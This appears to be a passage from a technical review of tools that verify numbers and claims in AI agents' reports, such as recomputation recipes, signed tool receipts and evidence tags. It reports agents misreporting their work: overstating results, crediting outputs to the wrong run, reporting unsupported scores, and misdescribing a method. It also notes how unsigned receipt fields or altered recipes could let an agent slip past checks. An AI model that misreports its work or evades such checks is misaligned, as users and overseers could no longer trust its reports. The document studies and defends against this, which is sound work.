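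They also examined 300 numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers. About 4% were wrong, and many of the errors they describe involve rounding, units or denominators. One agent reported a difference of 48 percentage points when the data showed 48 episodes out of 200, which is 24 points. The agents in that study often calculated new results from raw data, which can introduce different errors than copying a saved result into a sentence.

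Coding agents seem to go wrong in another way, mostly by overstating their work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, classified 339 false or unsupported claims from real conversations with software developers. The agent overstated what it had achieved in 69% of them and credited real evidence to the wrong thing in only 28 (8%). In one of those 28, an agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result belonged to the previous version. A value search could not catch that mistake because the claim contains no number.

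The 8% isn't directly comparable with Alfaqeeh and colleagues' 81%, which covers only numbers. Yang and colleagues also started from claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong. Developers soon notice when a supposedly finished program doesn't run, but they are much less likely to notice a plausible number from the wrong run, so misattribution is probably more common than those conversations suggest.

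## How can a value calculated from the outputs be checked?

The potency ratio and the pIC50 in the report on compounds A and B are both correct, but neither appears in any tool output. Agents write many calculated values like these, and nearly all of those in Nguyen and Bagci's study were correct. A checker that looks only for copied values would flag many of the correct ones and could not distinguish them from the few that were wrong.

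To check a calculated value, a program has to identify the recorded numbers used (the operands) and the formula that combined them, then test whether the result rounds to the number in the report. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in identifying the operands and the formula.

### Kinds of calculated value

In *HiTab* (2021), a dataset that pairs tables with sentences from statistical reports, annotators linked each quantity in a sentence to the table cells it came from. If a quantity needed more than one cell, they wrote the calculation as a spreadsheet formula, so "10 points higher" became =G23-G24. The formulas include sums, averages, differences, ratios and maximums. Scientific reports also need logarithms, percentage changes and confidence intervals.

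The table below lists nine kinds of calculated value, most of them using the two compounds. The last three columns give likely failures, based on how each checker works. Researchers have measured only some of these failures.

| Kind | Example | Value match | Entailment model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | 40 nM is a pIC50 of 7.4 | Flags it, because no output contains 7.4 | Has two different numbers and no rule connecting them | May overlook "nano" and take the logarithm of 40 |
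| Difference | A's log S is 1.5 higher than B's | Flags it, or matches an unrelated 1.5 | Has no text that states the gap | May lose a minus sign |
| Ratio | A's IC50 is 6.25 times B's | Flags it | Gets half the evidence from each output | May accept the ratio upside down |
| Percentage change | B's IC50 is 84% lower than A's | Flags it, or matches an unrelated 0.84 | May treat "84%" and "84 points" as paraphrases | May divide by the wrong starting value |
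| Mean or total | The mean IC50 is 145 nM | Flags it | Needs every row at once | May include a row that doesn't belong |
| Confidence interval | Accuracy is 0.9975 (0.9965 to 0.9985) | Flags both ends | Has no formula for the ends | May assume a different formula |
| Count | One of the three predictors failed | Skips small whole numbers | Needs all three outputs at once | May count duplicates in a long list |
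| Ranking or maximum | The lowest IC50 was 40 nM | Accepts it because 40 is there, even if another compound had 12 | Confirms that B's IC50 is 40, but not that it is the lowest | May miss a row outside its input |
| Verbal comparison | B is six times as potent as A | Skips the word "six" | Has no text about potency | May forget that a lower IC50 means higher potency |

Percentages are especially hard to check because the same two numbers can give different percentages. B's IC50 is 84% lower than A's (210/250), but A's is 525% higher than B's (210/40). A drop from 60% to 45% is 15 percentage points, or 25% of the starting value. A checker has to determine which comparison the sentence describes before calculating it.

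### Evidence of false alarms and misses

Nguyen and Bagci tested how well calculated numbers can be checked by searching for stored values with matching labels. Two language models audited a random sample of 300 numbers against the raw data and agreed that 13 were wrong and 193 were right. The search flagged only one of the 13 errors, along with 22 of the 193 correct numbers. In a test on realistic edits, more than eight in ten of the numbers it flagged were correct results of new analyses, and fewer than one in ten were errors.

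False alarms do more damage when software acts on them automatically. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a research agent that keeps a registry of the means, standard deviations and individual runs from its experiments. The system rejects the whole document if a number in the abstract, results or experiments section doesn't match the registry. It could therefore reject a paper for correctly stating that one method's mean error is 12% lower than another's, because the registry holds the two means but not the 12%.

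There is less evidence on entailment models. *FinGround* (2026), a checker for financial answers, sends calculated claims to a separate procedure because ordinary entailment is "insufficient" for them, but the paper doesn't report how often entailment fails. Alvarez and colleagues' checker scored low on claims that count or summarize records, which also suggests that entailment is insufficient for calculated claims.

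Language models can usually do the arithmetic but may still misread what the numbers are supposed to add up to. In *FinVerBench* (2026), a test on company accounts, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 95.3% of the error-free statements, 41 in total. Its arithmetic was right in 39 of those 41 cases. For Cisco, it correctly added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then objected that the statement gave a different figure for total current assets. The figures differed because the statement left out some of the items in that total. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but a model could make the same mistake with a scientific table that lists three runs but reports a mean over five.

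Language-model judges also often accept wrong answers. In *VeriFin*, Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026) gave a judge answers to 600 financial questions written by Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model. The judge accepted 87 of the roughly 230 wrong answers and fewer than half of the right ones. When the stronger GPT-5.5 answered the same questions, the judge accepted only one wrong answer, but it accepted 31 on a different set of 403 questions.

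### Searching for a formula

One way to check a calculated value is to search for any combination of outputs that gives it. If the outputs contain 250 and 40 and the reported value is 6.25, a program can find that 250 divided by 40 gives 6.25 without the agent's help.

Unfortunately, the same search will find formulas for wrong numbers. Suppose the tools returned 100 values, and the program tries five operations on every pair: sum, product, difference, ratio and percentage change. There are 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs. The order matters for differences, ratios and percentage changes, so each of those operations gives 9,900 results. It doesn't matter for sums and products, which give 4,950 each. The total is

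3 × 9,900 + 2 × 4,950 = 4 × 100 × 99 = 39,600 candidates.

Searching every pair of 100 values produces too many chance matches. Suppose the values are accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the program divides the smaller value in each pair by the larger, the 4,950 ratios also spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, about five of them round to any given three-decimal number in that range. The other operations add more matches, so the search would find a calculation that matches almost any wrong accuracy. Allowing averages makes the search useless, because 100 values have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, each with its own mean.

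*FinGround* keeps the search manageable by trying only formulas used in finance. It matches each calculated claim to one of 47 templates, finds the operands in table cells, and accepts a result within 0.5% of the reported number. Its F1 on calculated claims was 90.2%. In a trial with analysts, the system missed 27 hallucinations across 1,847 queries, and 56% of the missed hallucinations were calculated claims whose operands were not in the text it had retrieved.

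A chemistry lab could write a similar list for routine calculations such as pIC50s and ratios of IC50s, but the list wouldn't cover a statistic that an agent devised for one paper. A calculation can also fit a template but use the wrong operands, as when a ratio divides compound A's IC50 by the wrong compound's.

### Asking the agent for its formula

The agent that writes a number is in the best position to state how it got there. For the potency ratio, it could declare that it divided the IC50 from A's binding call by the IC50 from B's. A program then looks up the two operands, does the division and compares the result with the report. The 39,600 candidates become one. (Some systems record calculations as a graph during the run, so the formula is already on file.)

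*Vibe-Trading* has its financial agents submit a hidden list of such declarations with each answer, giving the sources of the numbers. For a calculated number, the software requires accepted evidence for each operand and an expression that produces the reported result. Files that the model wrote or edited don't count as output from the calculation engine, even if their contents match a real result, because an agent could otherwise create its own operands.

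However, the published test doesn't show how well the software checks declared formulas, because every correct value in it came directly from a simulation's output. The test used 24 claims about four performance measures from two trading simulations. Eight claims were correct, eight gave a value from the wrong run, and eight gave an invented value. The full checker judged all 24 correctly, while a simple value search accepted all eight from the wrong run.

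*Vibe-Trading* also describes four complete trials with a real model, two on option pricing and two on measuring financial risk. The agent saved the correct results in all four, but the software released only one answer in full. It removed figures it couldn't support from two others, and in the fourth it did not confirm results the agent had calculated correctly. Four trials are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that a strict check can withhold correct results.

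The software missed an error in both option-pricing reports. Theta measures how quickly an option loses value as time passes. The tool returned theta per day, but the reports described it as an annual figure. The number was correct and came from the right call, but a reader would underestimate the yearly loss by a factor of several hundred. Checking the number won't catch this error unless the tool also returns the unit in a form that a program can compare with the sentence.

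### Taking the formula from an independent source

If the agent misunderstands what the sentence describes, the formula it declares will probably contain the same misunderstanding. VeriFin avoids this by determining the formula without using the answer. It works on company filings in XBRL, a format that labels each figure with its accounting concept, period and unit.

A language model first proposes which figures and formula the question needs. VeriFin uses the formula only if it can find it in the question, in the calculation rules that the company filed, in a registry of standard financial measures, or in a definition in the filing itself. It then takes the operands from the filing and passes everything to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of equations and inequalities can all be true together. The conditions are

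*x*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ for every operand, *v* = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), and |*v* − *a*| ≤ τ,

where *m*ᵢ is the filed value, *f* is the formula, *a* is the answer to be checked and τ is half a unit in the last reported place.

One question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year. The filing lists $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs, so the total is $62,151 million. An answer of $57,467 million fails because it is the 2024 total, but a simple value search would accept it, since that figure appears in the same table.

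Hall and colleagues tested answers from six language models on three datasets, and VeriFin accepted no wrong answers in any of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-30B on the 600-question set, VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers, while the judge accepted 166. VeriFin also rejected 63 correct answers, about one in six.

VeriFin made some of those rejections because it correctly calculated the wrong quantity. In one case, it compared a correct figure for 2025 with facts from 2026. In another, it mistook the value of property and equipment after depreciation for the value before depreciation, then adjusted for depreciation again. Such mistakes are less dangerous in an independent checker than in the agent's own formula, because they usually make the checker reject a correct answer, whereas a mistake in the agent's formula supports the agent's wrong number.

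The 600 questions also favoured VeriFin, because Hall and colleagues built them from the same filed calculation rules that the software reads. VeriFin gave no verdict on 20 of GPT-5.5's answers to 67 questions from an older benchmark, even though 19 of the registry's 59 measures were specific to that benchmark. Scientific tools rarely return output as well labelled as a company filing, so a scientific version would probably leave more answers undecided, at least until someone wrote its registry.

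### Recomputing from the data

Nguyen and Bagci's PaperAnchor goes back to the raw files. For each number, the agent writes a "recipe", which is a few lines of Python that return the unrounded value, plus one line saying what it computes. A recipe for the potency ratio would load the binding results and divide A's IC50 by B's. The number passes if

- the recipe's value rounds to the printed number,
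- the recipe reads one or more data files that haven't changed since the writing session began, and no written notes, and
- the recipe doesn't contain the printed number or call a rounding function.

Without the last condition, an agent could write a recipe that just returns 6.25.

Rerunning the recipes caught 12 of the 13 errors in the random sample, while the value search caught one. The two methods wrongly flagged similar numbers of the 193 correct values, 24 and 22 respectively. When people recomputed 122 of the numbers by hand, they found 16 errors, including two that both language models had marked as correct. Rerunning the recipes had caught 14 of the 16.

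In both misses, the recipe correctly computed a slightly different quantity from the one the paper described. One paper reported 14 data series, and the recipe counted 14, but two were variants of series already on the list. The other paper reported a rate of 19.6% when the data gave 19.7% (88 of 446 answers), and the recipe had used a different denominator. Of the 24 false alarms, eight came from recipes that computed something other than what the sentence described, and seven came from recipes that broke the rules by reading a written note.

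A plausible recipe can mislead human and machine reviewers as well. In an earlier audit, language models that could read the recipes labelled 40 numbers as errors. A second audit, done without the recipes, reached different verdicts on 17 of them. In about ten of those 17, the first audit's models had followed a recipe for the wrong quantity. Reviewers should therefore work out what the sentence requires before they look at the agent's calculation.

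A strong language model makes different mistakes from the recipes. An audit by Claude Opus 5.5, set to flag no more correct numbers than the recipes did in the main sample, caught 12 of the 16 errors people had found. It missed some rounding mistakes and some errors in numbers it never listed. Together, the audit and the recipes caught all 16 errors but also flagged 31 correct numbers. Nguyen and Bagci suggest comparing each recipe's one-line description with the sentence, which would address the cause of both of the recipes' misses, but they haven't tested this.

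An agent could also cheat by changing a recipe until it gives the wrong number. Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 papers and found no case of this, even when the prompt included a note from the lead author saying that the headline results must not get weaker. Each planted error was in a number whose recipe already worked, so the agents never had to admit that their own calculation was wrong.

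### Claims about a whole table

A claim that gives a count or ranking, or uses a word such as "most", may depend on thousands of rows. In *EVERGREEN*, Lee, Yeom and colleagues (2026) check such claims by having a language model turn each one into a database query. They tested the system on restaurant reviews and customer-service conversations.

One claim is that every McDonald's location in a set of reviews has multiple complaints about poor service. The set has 1,813 reviews of 62 locations. A language model reads one review at a time and labels whether it complains about service. The database, rather than the model, then counts the complaints for each location and checks that every count is at least two.

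Most tool outputs would be easier to check, because the relevant columns are already numbers. To test "most compounds in the screen have a log S above −4", a query can calculate the share of rows above −4 and check whether it exceeds one half. Once the query is written, the check doesn't need a language model.

On 32 claims, half of them true, EVERGREEN's F1 was 0.94 with a strong language model and 0.87 with a much weaker one. The best outside method, in which a language model writes its own Python programs, reached 0.83 at seven times the cost. However, Lee and colleagues produced the reference answers by running hand-written queries through EVERGREEN, with three strong models voting on each label, which probably favours their method. One of the researchers checked 104 of the labels without seeing the vote and agreed with 98.1% of them, but this did not test the choice of queries.

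The result of checking a claim such as "the top-ranked location for service" depends heavily on the choice of query. EVERGREEN's example ranks locations by the share of service-related reviews that praise the service, but ranking them by the number of reviews that praise it could produce a different winner. Vague words cause the same problem, so Lee and colleagues gave every system a threshold for them, such as at least 10% for "common".

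A ranking can also be in the wrong order. EVERGREEN ranks from highest to lowest unless the query says otherwise. A query for the most potent compound that used this default would rank A first, because A has the higher IC50. The checker would then reject the true claim that B is more potent, even though the calculation was correct.

### VeriLoop's number rules

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoop*, combine simple rules with a language-model auditor. The rules compare the numbers in a report with the logs, but they don't recompute anything, so they show what happens when a checker has no procedure for calculated values. There are four of them:

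- The sign rule flags a positive number if the logs contain only its negative.
- The source rule applies when a line of the report cites a particular log, and flags any number on that line that the log doesn't contain.
- The pair rule flags a mean and its ± value, or the two ends of an interval, unless they appear together on one line of a log.
- The tracing rule flags any number with three or more decimals that appears in no log, after allowing for rounding and for fractions written as percentages.

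Other rules scan the agent's code for warning signs, such as a result typed into a print statement or made-up data that a script uses when a file is missing.

Yang and colleagues tested all this on 16 workspaces, each with an agent's code, logs and report. Seven had a serious defect, and nine were clean. Two of the defects occurred naturally, and the researchers created the other five by altering clean work. Each language-model auditor examined every workspace three times. The last three columns of the table count the runs in which the auditor blocked the report.

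| Workspace | Rules | Claude Haiku | Claude Sonnet | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defective** | | | | |
| Division by the wrong sample size | Passed | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wrong monthly total | Blocked, for another reason | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Made-up data and a wrong number | Blocked | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Reversed sign | Blocked | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Tuning on the test data | Blocked | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
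| Result typed into the code | Blocked | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Conclusion too strong for the results | Passed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| **Clean** | | | | |
| Correct interval that is not in the logs | Blocked | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| "1.4598 percentage points below" | Blocked | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Seven other workspaces | Passed | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

The rules blocked five of the seven defective workspaces, or 71% (95% interval, 36% to 92%), but only four of these blocks were for the actual defect. In the fifth workspace, the report gave a sales total of 720.591, but the monthly figures in the log add up to 720.587. After the researchers corrected the total, the rules still blocked the report because of 28 other figures that the agent had converted to millions of dollars. The rules don't add up columns, so they had blocked the defective report only by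 luck. *FinGround*'s method does add up columns, but it would miss this error of 0.004 because its 0.5% tolerance allows an error of 3.6 here.

Both false alarms on clean workspaces involved correct numbers. In the first, a model had made 25 errors on 10,000 test items, so its accuracy was *p* = 0.9975. The report gave a 95% confidence interval and said that it used the normal approximation, which is

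*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.9975 ± 1.96 × √(0.9975 × 0.0025 / 10,000) ≈ 0.9975 ± 0.00098.

This gives 0.9965 to 0.9985, as reported. The log contained the 25 errors and the accuracy but not the interval's endpoints, so the rules flagged a correct calculation. A checker that recomputed the interval would also need the formula used, because another standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives 0.9963 to 0.9983 for the same counts.

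In the other clean workspace, the log recorded a difference of −1.4598, and the report described a result as 1.4598 percentage points "below" another. The two agree, because "below" indicates that the difference is negative. The sign rule compares only the numbers, so it flagged the positive 1.4598. Ignoring signs would be worse, because the rules would miss a real reversal like the one in the table. A later version of VeriLoop allows for wording like "below", but the researchers haven't yet tested it on new reports.

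The natural defect that the rules missed was a script that divided the errors for one segment of the data by the size of the whole dataset. The script ran without an error message and logged the results, and the report's numbers matched the log. Suppose the segment held 50 of 200 points. Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so dividing by 200 instead of 50 would halve it. A recipe that reads the logged result would also accept the wrong value, and so would one that starts from the raw data but repeats the wrong denominator.

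To measure false alarms, Yang and colleagues froze the rules and ran them on 21 unseen tasks, 18 of which the agent completed. The rules checked 289 numbers and wrongly flagged two, or 0.69%. One was 0.425, the midpoint of 0.75 and 0.10, which the code had calculated but not printed. The other was 3.542, which the agent had copied correctly from an input file that the rules didn't search.

That false-alarm rate is encouraging, but it is low partly because the rules ignore numbers with fewer than three decimals. They would not trace a pIC50 of 7.4 or a ratio of 6.25, whether it was right or wrong. The 289 numbers they did check came from only 12 of the 18 reports. The two false alarms were in different reports, so the rules wrongly flagged two of those 12. The test couldn't measure recall, because none of the 18 reports made the errors that the tasks were designed to provoke.

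A little more evidence comes from seven example papers published by the developers of another research agent, AI-Researcher. VeriLoop flagged 32 of the 184 decimals in these papers. The researchers inspected all 32 and judged seven harmless, such as settings. The other 25 were results that were missing from the public logs or exceeded anything in them. One paper reported scores of up to 0.1226 on a measure where the highest logged value was 0.0693. Some logs may be missing from the public files, so this doesn't prove that the agent invented the results, but readers would want to know that the available logs don't support them.

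The language-model auditors did better than the rules on the 16 workspaces. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, got every verdict right in all three runs. Claude Haiku caught every defect but raised two false alarms, each in only one run. Claude Sonnet, normally the stronger of the two Claude models, missed the denominator bug every time, including in three further runs where it received a summary from the agent that had done the work. With so few workspaces, these differences could easily be due to chance. All three auditors caught all five defects the researchers had planted, which suggests that planted errors are easier to find than natural ones.

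The scores also depend on how the researchers labelled the confidence interval. They first labelled its workspace defective because they considered the interval fabricated. They changed the label to clean after deciding that a value correctly calculated from logged counts is acceptable if the report describes the calculation. Under the original label, the rules would have blocked six of eight defective workspaces and wrongly flagged only one of eight clean ones. Codex would have caught seven of the eight defective workspaces, and no auditor would have had a perfect score.

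The new label seems right, since the interval can be calculated from the log with a formula named in the report. It is also consistent with the researchers' decision to count 0.425 as a false alarm. But they changed the label after seeing results, and nobody outside the team checked the labels. The researchers recommend passing the number flags to a language-model auditor instead of letting them block a report, except in projects that require agents to log every calculated number. Meeting that requirement often takes only one extra line of code. If the agent had printed the ends of its interval when it calculated them, the rules would have found both.

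## What is gained when the agent must name the tool call behind each claim?

A checker that receives only a finished report has to guess where each number came from. If the agent names the tool call behind each claim as it writes, the checker can test the claim against that call's recorded output. Nguyen and Bagci describe this as replacing the broad question of whether anything in the files supports a number with the narrow question of whether a particular computation produces it.

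Suppose the software that ran the tools for compounds A and B had numbered the calls. Calls 1 and 2 predicted binding for A and B, calls 3 and 4 predicted their solubility, and call 5 was the toxicity prediction that timed out. The agent must now give a call number with each claim.

| Claim | Call named | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| B's IC50 is 40 nM | 2 | Passes, because the call returned 40 nM for B |
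| B is about six times as potent as A | 1 and 2, with the division | Passes, because 250 / 40 = 6.25 |
| A's log S is −4.7 | 3 | Fails, because the call returned −3.2 |
| A's log S is −4.7 | 4 | The value matches, but the call's input was B |
| Both compounds are non-toxic | 5 | Fails, because the call returned nothing |

Suppose an agent reports compound B's solubility (log S) as compound A's. It can plausibly name only two tool calls as the source, and either one exposes the error. If it names the solubility call for A, the reported value doesn't match the output. If it names the call for B, the value matches, but the recorded input is the wrong compound.

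Chance matches also become rare, since a random three-decimal number between 0 and 1 has about a 0.1% chance of matching the one value the agent named.

A failed check is also more informative when the agent names the tool call. The checker built by Alfaqeeh and colleagues often overlooks the right entry, so a failed check may not mean the claim is wrong. If the agent chose the entry itself and the value there differs from the claim, either the number or the link is wrong, and the agent has an error to fix.

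### Links from the text to the code

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, an early system of this kind, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that turns a dataset into a complete research paper. Before the model writes the results section, the software labels every number in the material it gives the model. The model must hyperlink each number it writes to one of those labels. A rule-based check sends the text back if any number lacks a link or its link doesn't match the label.

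For a calculated value, the model writes a formula with linked inputs and a short explanation. For example, it could write the potency ratio as 250 / 40, and the software would compute and print 6.25. A reader who clicks on the result reaches the formula in an appendix, then the table of inputs, then the output file behind the table, and then the lines of code that wrote the file.

If the model needs a number it doesn't have, it is instructed to write "[unknown]", which stops the entire run. This is drastic, but it gives the model an alternative to inventing a value.

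Ifargan and colleagues read ten papers on questions the system had chosen and found eight correct apart from minor wording. One of the other two contained a faulty analysis, and in the other the system misinterpreted a correct one. When the system tried to reproduce a published study of newborn care, all ten analyses were correct, but it misinterpreted the results in two of the papers. The researchers added the hyperlinks after producing these papers, so the counts can't be used to estimate how many errors the links prevent. But a link to the analysis would not prevent the system from misinterpreting a correct analysis, as it did in three of these papers.

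### Signed receipts

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) applies the idea to single tool calls. It describes NabaOS, a system for personal assistants that do tasks such as searching a user's email. When the model requests a tool, separate software runs it, writes a receipt, and gives the model the output and the receipt's identifier.

Each receipt contains its identifier, the tool's name, the time and duration of the call, the number of results, and a few facts extracted from the output, such as a sender's name or a price. It also contains separate hashes of the inputs and the output, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened.

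The signature protects less than the paper implies. Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate it, but the printed formula covers only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. It leaves out the result count and the extracted facts, which the checker compares with the agent's claims. Unless the software signs more than the formula shows, anyone who can edit the stored receipts could change A's log S from −3.2 to −4.7 without invalidating the signature.

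The model can't exploit unsigned fields just by writing a false sentence, but an agent with access to the folder of receipts might. The simplest remedy is to sign every field. A checker could also keep the raw output, confirm its hash, and extract the facts again. Repeating the extraction with better code would also catch honest mistakes that signing would preserve, such as a program dropping the unit from an IC50.

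The model also tags each claim with the kind of evidence behind it, using categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. The table illustrates the main categories with the two compounds.

| Tag | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The receipt is genuine, and its count and facts match the claim | B's IC50 is 40 nM |
| Inferred | The facts behind the inference are in the receipts | B is about six times as potent as A |
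| Absent | The call returned zero results | The search found no toxicity records for B |
| Outside source | The agent fetched the source it cites | A paper reports that B is stable |
| Ungrounded | None, so the software flags the claim | Both compounds are non-toxic |

The check on inferences is weak because it confirms that both IC50s exist but not that the conclusion follows from them. "B is sixty times as potent as A" would also pass. Having the agent declare its formula and a program recompute the result would catch that error. The check on absence also has a gap, because the receipt doesn't record whether the call succeeded. If the software recorded a timeout as zero results, a failed search would look the same as one that found nothing.

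### How well the receipts worked

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios in four languages. He planted errors in 1,200 of them, 200 of each type, and left 600 clean.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as a changed price | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as an observation | 82.3% |
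| A web source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios. A checker that compared the text of each claim with that of the outputs caught 52% of the errors and flagged 18% of the clean scenarios. Receipts help with errors like these.

The exact percentages are less trustworthy. Every type has the same number of cases, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates, which is 87%, but Basu gives 91%. None of the six rates corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 200 either, so they may be averages over several runs. NabaOS also missed some invented tool calls, which is odd because looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail. The misses may come from the step that reads the model's answer.

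A more important limitation for science is that the six error types don't include crediting a real value to the wrong call, which was the usual fault in the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled.

The tags also depend on the model's cooperation. Claude models supplied them in about 92% of responses, GPT-4 in 88% and open-weight models in 85%. NabaOS treats a response without tags as entirely ungrounded, which is cautious but means that roughly one response in ten goes unconfirmed for a clerical reason. "Ungrounded" certainly doesn't mean false here, since 71.2% of the claims in that category were correct. (For "fully verified" claims the figure was 98.7%.)

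Asking an agent to use a check may achieve even less than asking it for tags. Nguyen and Bagci offered their main writing agent a tool that recomputed its numbers, and as many planted errors remained as without the tool. When software ran the same check automatically after each edit and reported any failures to the agent, the agent corrected every planted error, as did agents built on two other models. Interrupting the agent wasn't enough, because most of the errors survived when the software blocked edits at a similar rate without checking anything.

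### Evidence tags in ScientistOne

Google Cloud's research agent *ScientistOne*, released in May 2026, writes an outline before it writes the paper, and tags every factual claim in the outline with its evidence. Each tag points to a log line, a score file, a citation, or the result of an ablation, which is an experiment that removes part of a method to see what that part contributes.

A deterministic check confirms that each tagged item exists and that the headline score comes from the best run. A language model then looks for contradictions and exaggerated claims, and the agent rewrites or drops what failed. After at most two rounds, the agent writes the paper from the corrected outline.

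The draft can still differ from the outline, so a claim verifier checks it again. The verifier compares each number with the tagged log line and the lines around it, allowing for changes such as converting seconds to milliseconds. For citations, it uses a language model to judge whether the cited paper's abstract supports the statement. For descriptions of the method, it checks for wording shared with the log. It drops any claim the agent tagged as unsourced. The agent then removes the tags, so readers of the final paper can't follow the links as they can in data-to-paper.

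The researchers compared ScientistOne with four other systems on five computing problems. Every system used Gemini 3.1 Pro and wrote three papers per problem. To verify a paper's headline score, the researchers reran the submitted code and checked whether the score matched within a small tolerance. They excluded one problem from this check because its scores depend on the hardware, which left 12 papers per system.

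| System | Scores that matched, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 |
| DeepScientist | 11 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 |

Evidence tags should prevent some of these failures. In four of AI Scientist-v2's seven failures, the paper's score came from a different experiment than the submitted code did. One paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation, when the chosen solution had scored 22.79. ScientistOne's first check would reject that number because it isn't the best run's score.

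Other failures had different causes, such as missing files that crashed some of AutoResearchClaw's programs. DeepScientist matched 11 of 12 without evidence tags, and a perfect result on 12 papers is compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. The comparison shows that ScientistOne reports its scores reliably, but it is weak evidence that the tags are the reason.

The researchers also measured the tags directly, using the numerical claim provenance rate, which is the share of numerical claims that match the log line the agent named. Across ScientistOne's 15 papers, the rate was 98.1% (627 of 639 claims). The researchers examined the 12 failures and found at most four real mismatches. Most of the others were checker errors, such as reading a subscript as a result, so the researchers estimated the true rate at about 99%.

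That correction can only raise the rate, because it applies to the failures and not the passes. Some of the 627 passes may also be wrong, especially since the check allows a 5% difference. The high score is unsurprising, because the claim verifier had already run nearly the same test on these papers and the agent had rewritten or removed the claims that failed.

One of the 15 papers still badly misdescribed its method. It presented a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, when the submitted code followed a fixed routing procedure and never called a language model. (Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, Google's summary of the project, give that phrase as an example of what the competing systems wrote. The paper lists it as ScientistOne's own error.)

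### A graph of variables and claims

VeriGraph (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a data-analysis agent, doesn't let the model type a measured value into a claim. The model has three commands to use in its Python code. The *bind* command fills a blank in a sentence with a variable's value, *infer* adds a conclusion based on existing claims and a stated reason, and *submit_answer* selects the claims that make up the answer.

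For the two compounds, the code might divide A's IC50 by B's and store the result in a variable called ratio. The agent would bind that variable to the sentence "A's IC50 is {ratio} times B's", and the software would fill in 6.25. The agent could then infer that B is about six times as potent as A, and state as its reason that a lower IC50 means higher potency.

The software connects these steps in a graph that runs from the data through the variables to the claims. A reader who doubts the conclusion can go back one step at a time to see whether the problem is in the data, the division, the sentence or the inference, which is much easier than reading the whole log.

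Jin and colleagues measure the result with a grounding rate. Like the RAGAS faithfulness score, it is the share of claims that a language model judges to be supported. VeriGraph's grounding rate was 87.61%. The best ordinary agent, GPT-5.4 with a Python tool, scored 78.52%. (The paper's text gives VeriGraph's lead as 14 points, but that is the lead over an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5. Over GPT-5.4 it is nine.)

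Even the nine-point lead is hard to interpret because the judge gets different evidence for the two kinds of agent. The evidence for an ordinary agent comes from the full log of its reasoning, code and outputs, while the evidence for VeriGraph comes from the claims in the graph, which the agent wrote itself and also uses to build its answer. If the agent bound B's log S to a sentence about A, the judge would probably find that sentence in the evidence and count the false claim as supported. Jin and colleagues found that the judge mostly agreed with a second language model on 50 examples, but both would have received the same misleading sentence.

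The grounding rate also does not account for what the agent fails to answer. One version of VeriGraph, which was trained on single steps but not whole tasks, reached a grounding rate of 95.01%. Its overall task score was 37.78, compared with 73.68 for the full version.

### Why a valid link can support a false sentence

As with Proof-Carrying Numbers, a valid link doesn't show that the words around the value are true. Jin and colleagues say that *bind* enforces provenance and "not semantic truth".

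An example from the VeriGraph paper seems to show that a claim can be linked to its calculation and still be wrong. VeriGraph analysed a set of card payments and reported that fee rates range from 10% to 99%, with a mean of 54.3%. The numbers come from the correct column of the fee file, and the graph links the claim to the calculation. But no card company keeps half of every payment, so the percent sign is almost certainly wrong. Following the link would confirm the 54.3 but would not correct the percent sign.

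An agent can get the direction of a comparison wrong in the same way. In the one DeepScientist paper whose score didn't match, the agent had treated a higher cost as better, so the worst result looked like the best.

A program can catch some of these errors if the record keeps the compound, the quantity and the unit in separate fields. For example, it could require any sentence that cites call 4 to mention B. This rule is crude because a sentence comparing A with B mentions both, so some cases need a judge that can interpret the sentence.

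The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes such a judge for DREAMS, an agent that runs simulations of materials. DREAMS gives every tool result a reference number and records the tool's settings, the purpose of the call, and the earlier results it used. A program first checks that each cited result exists and that the values match. A language model then checks whether the source makes sense for the claim and rejects what the developers call cross-wired references, such as a setting for one part of a simulation that cites a test of a different part.

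The developers tested the judge on 62 legitimate cases and 83 convincing fakes. Claude Fable 5, acting as the judge, approved three fakes and flagged one legitimate case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved one fake but flagged ten legitimate cases. The developers also used these cases to tune the judge's rules, so it would probably make more mistakes on new ones.

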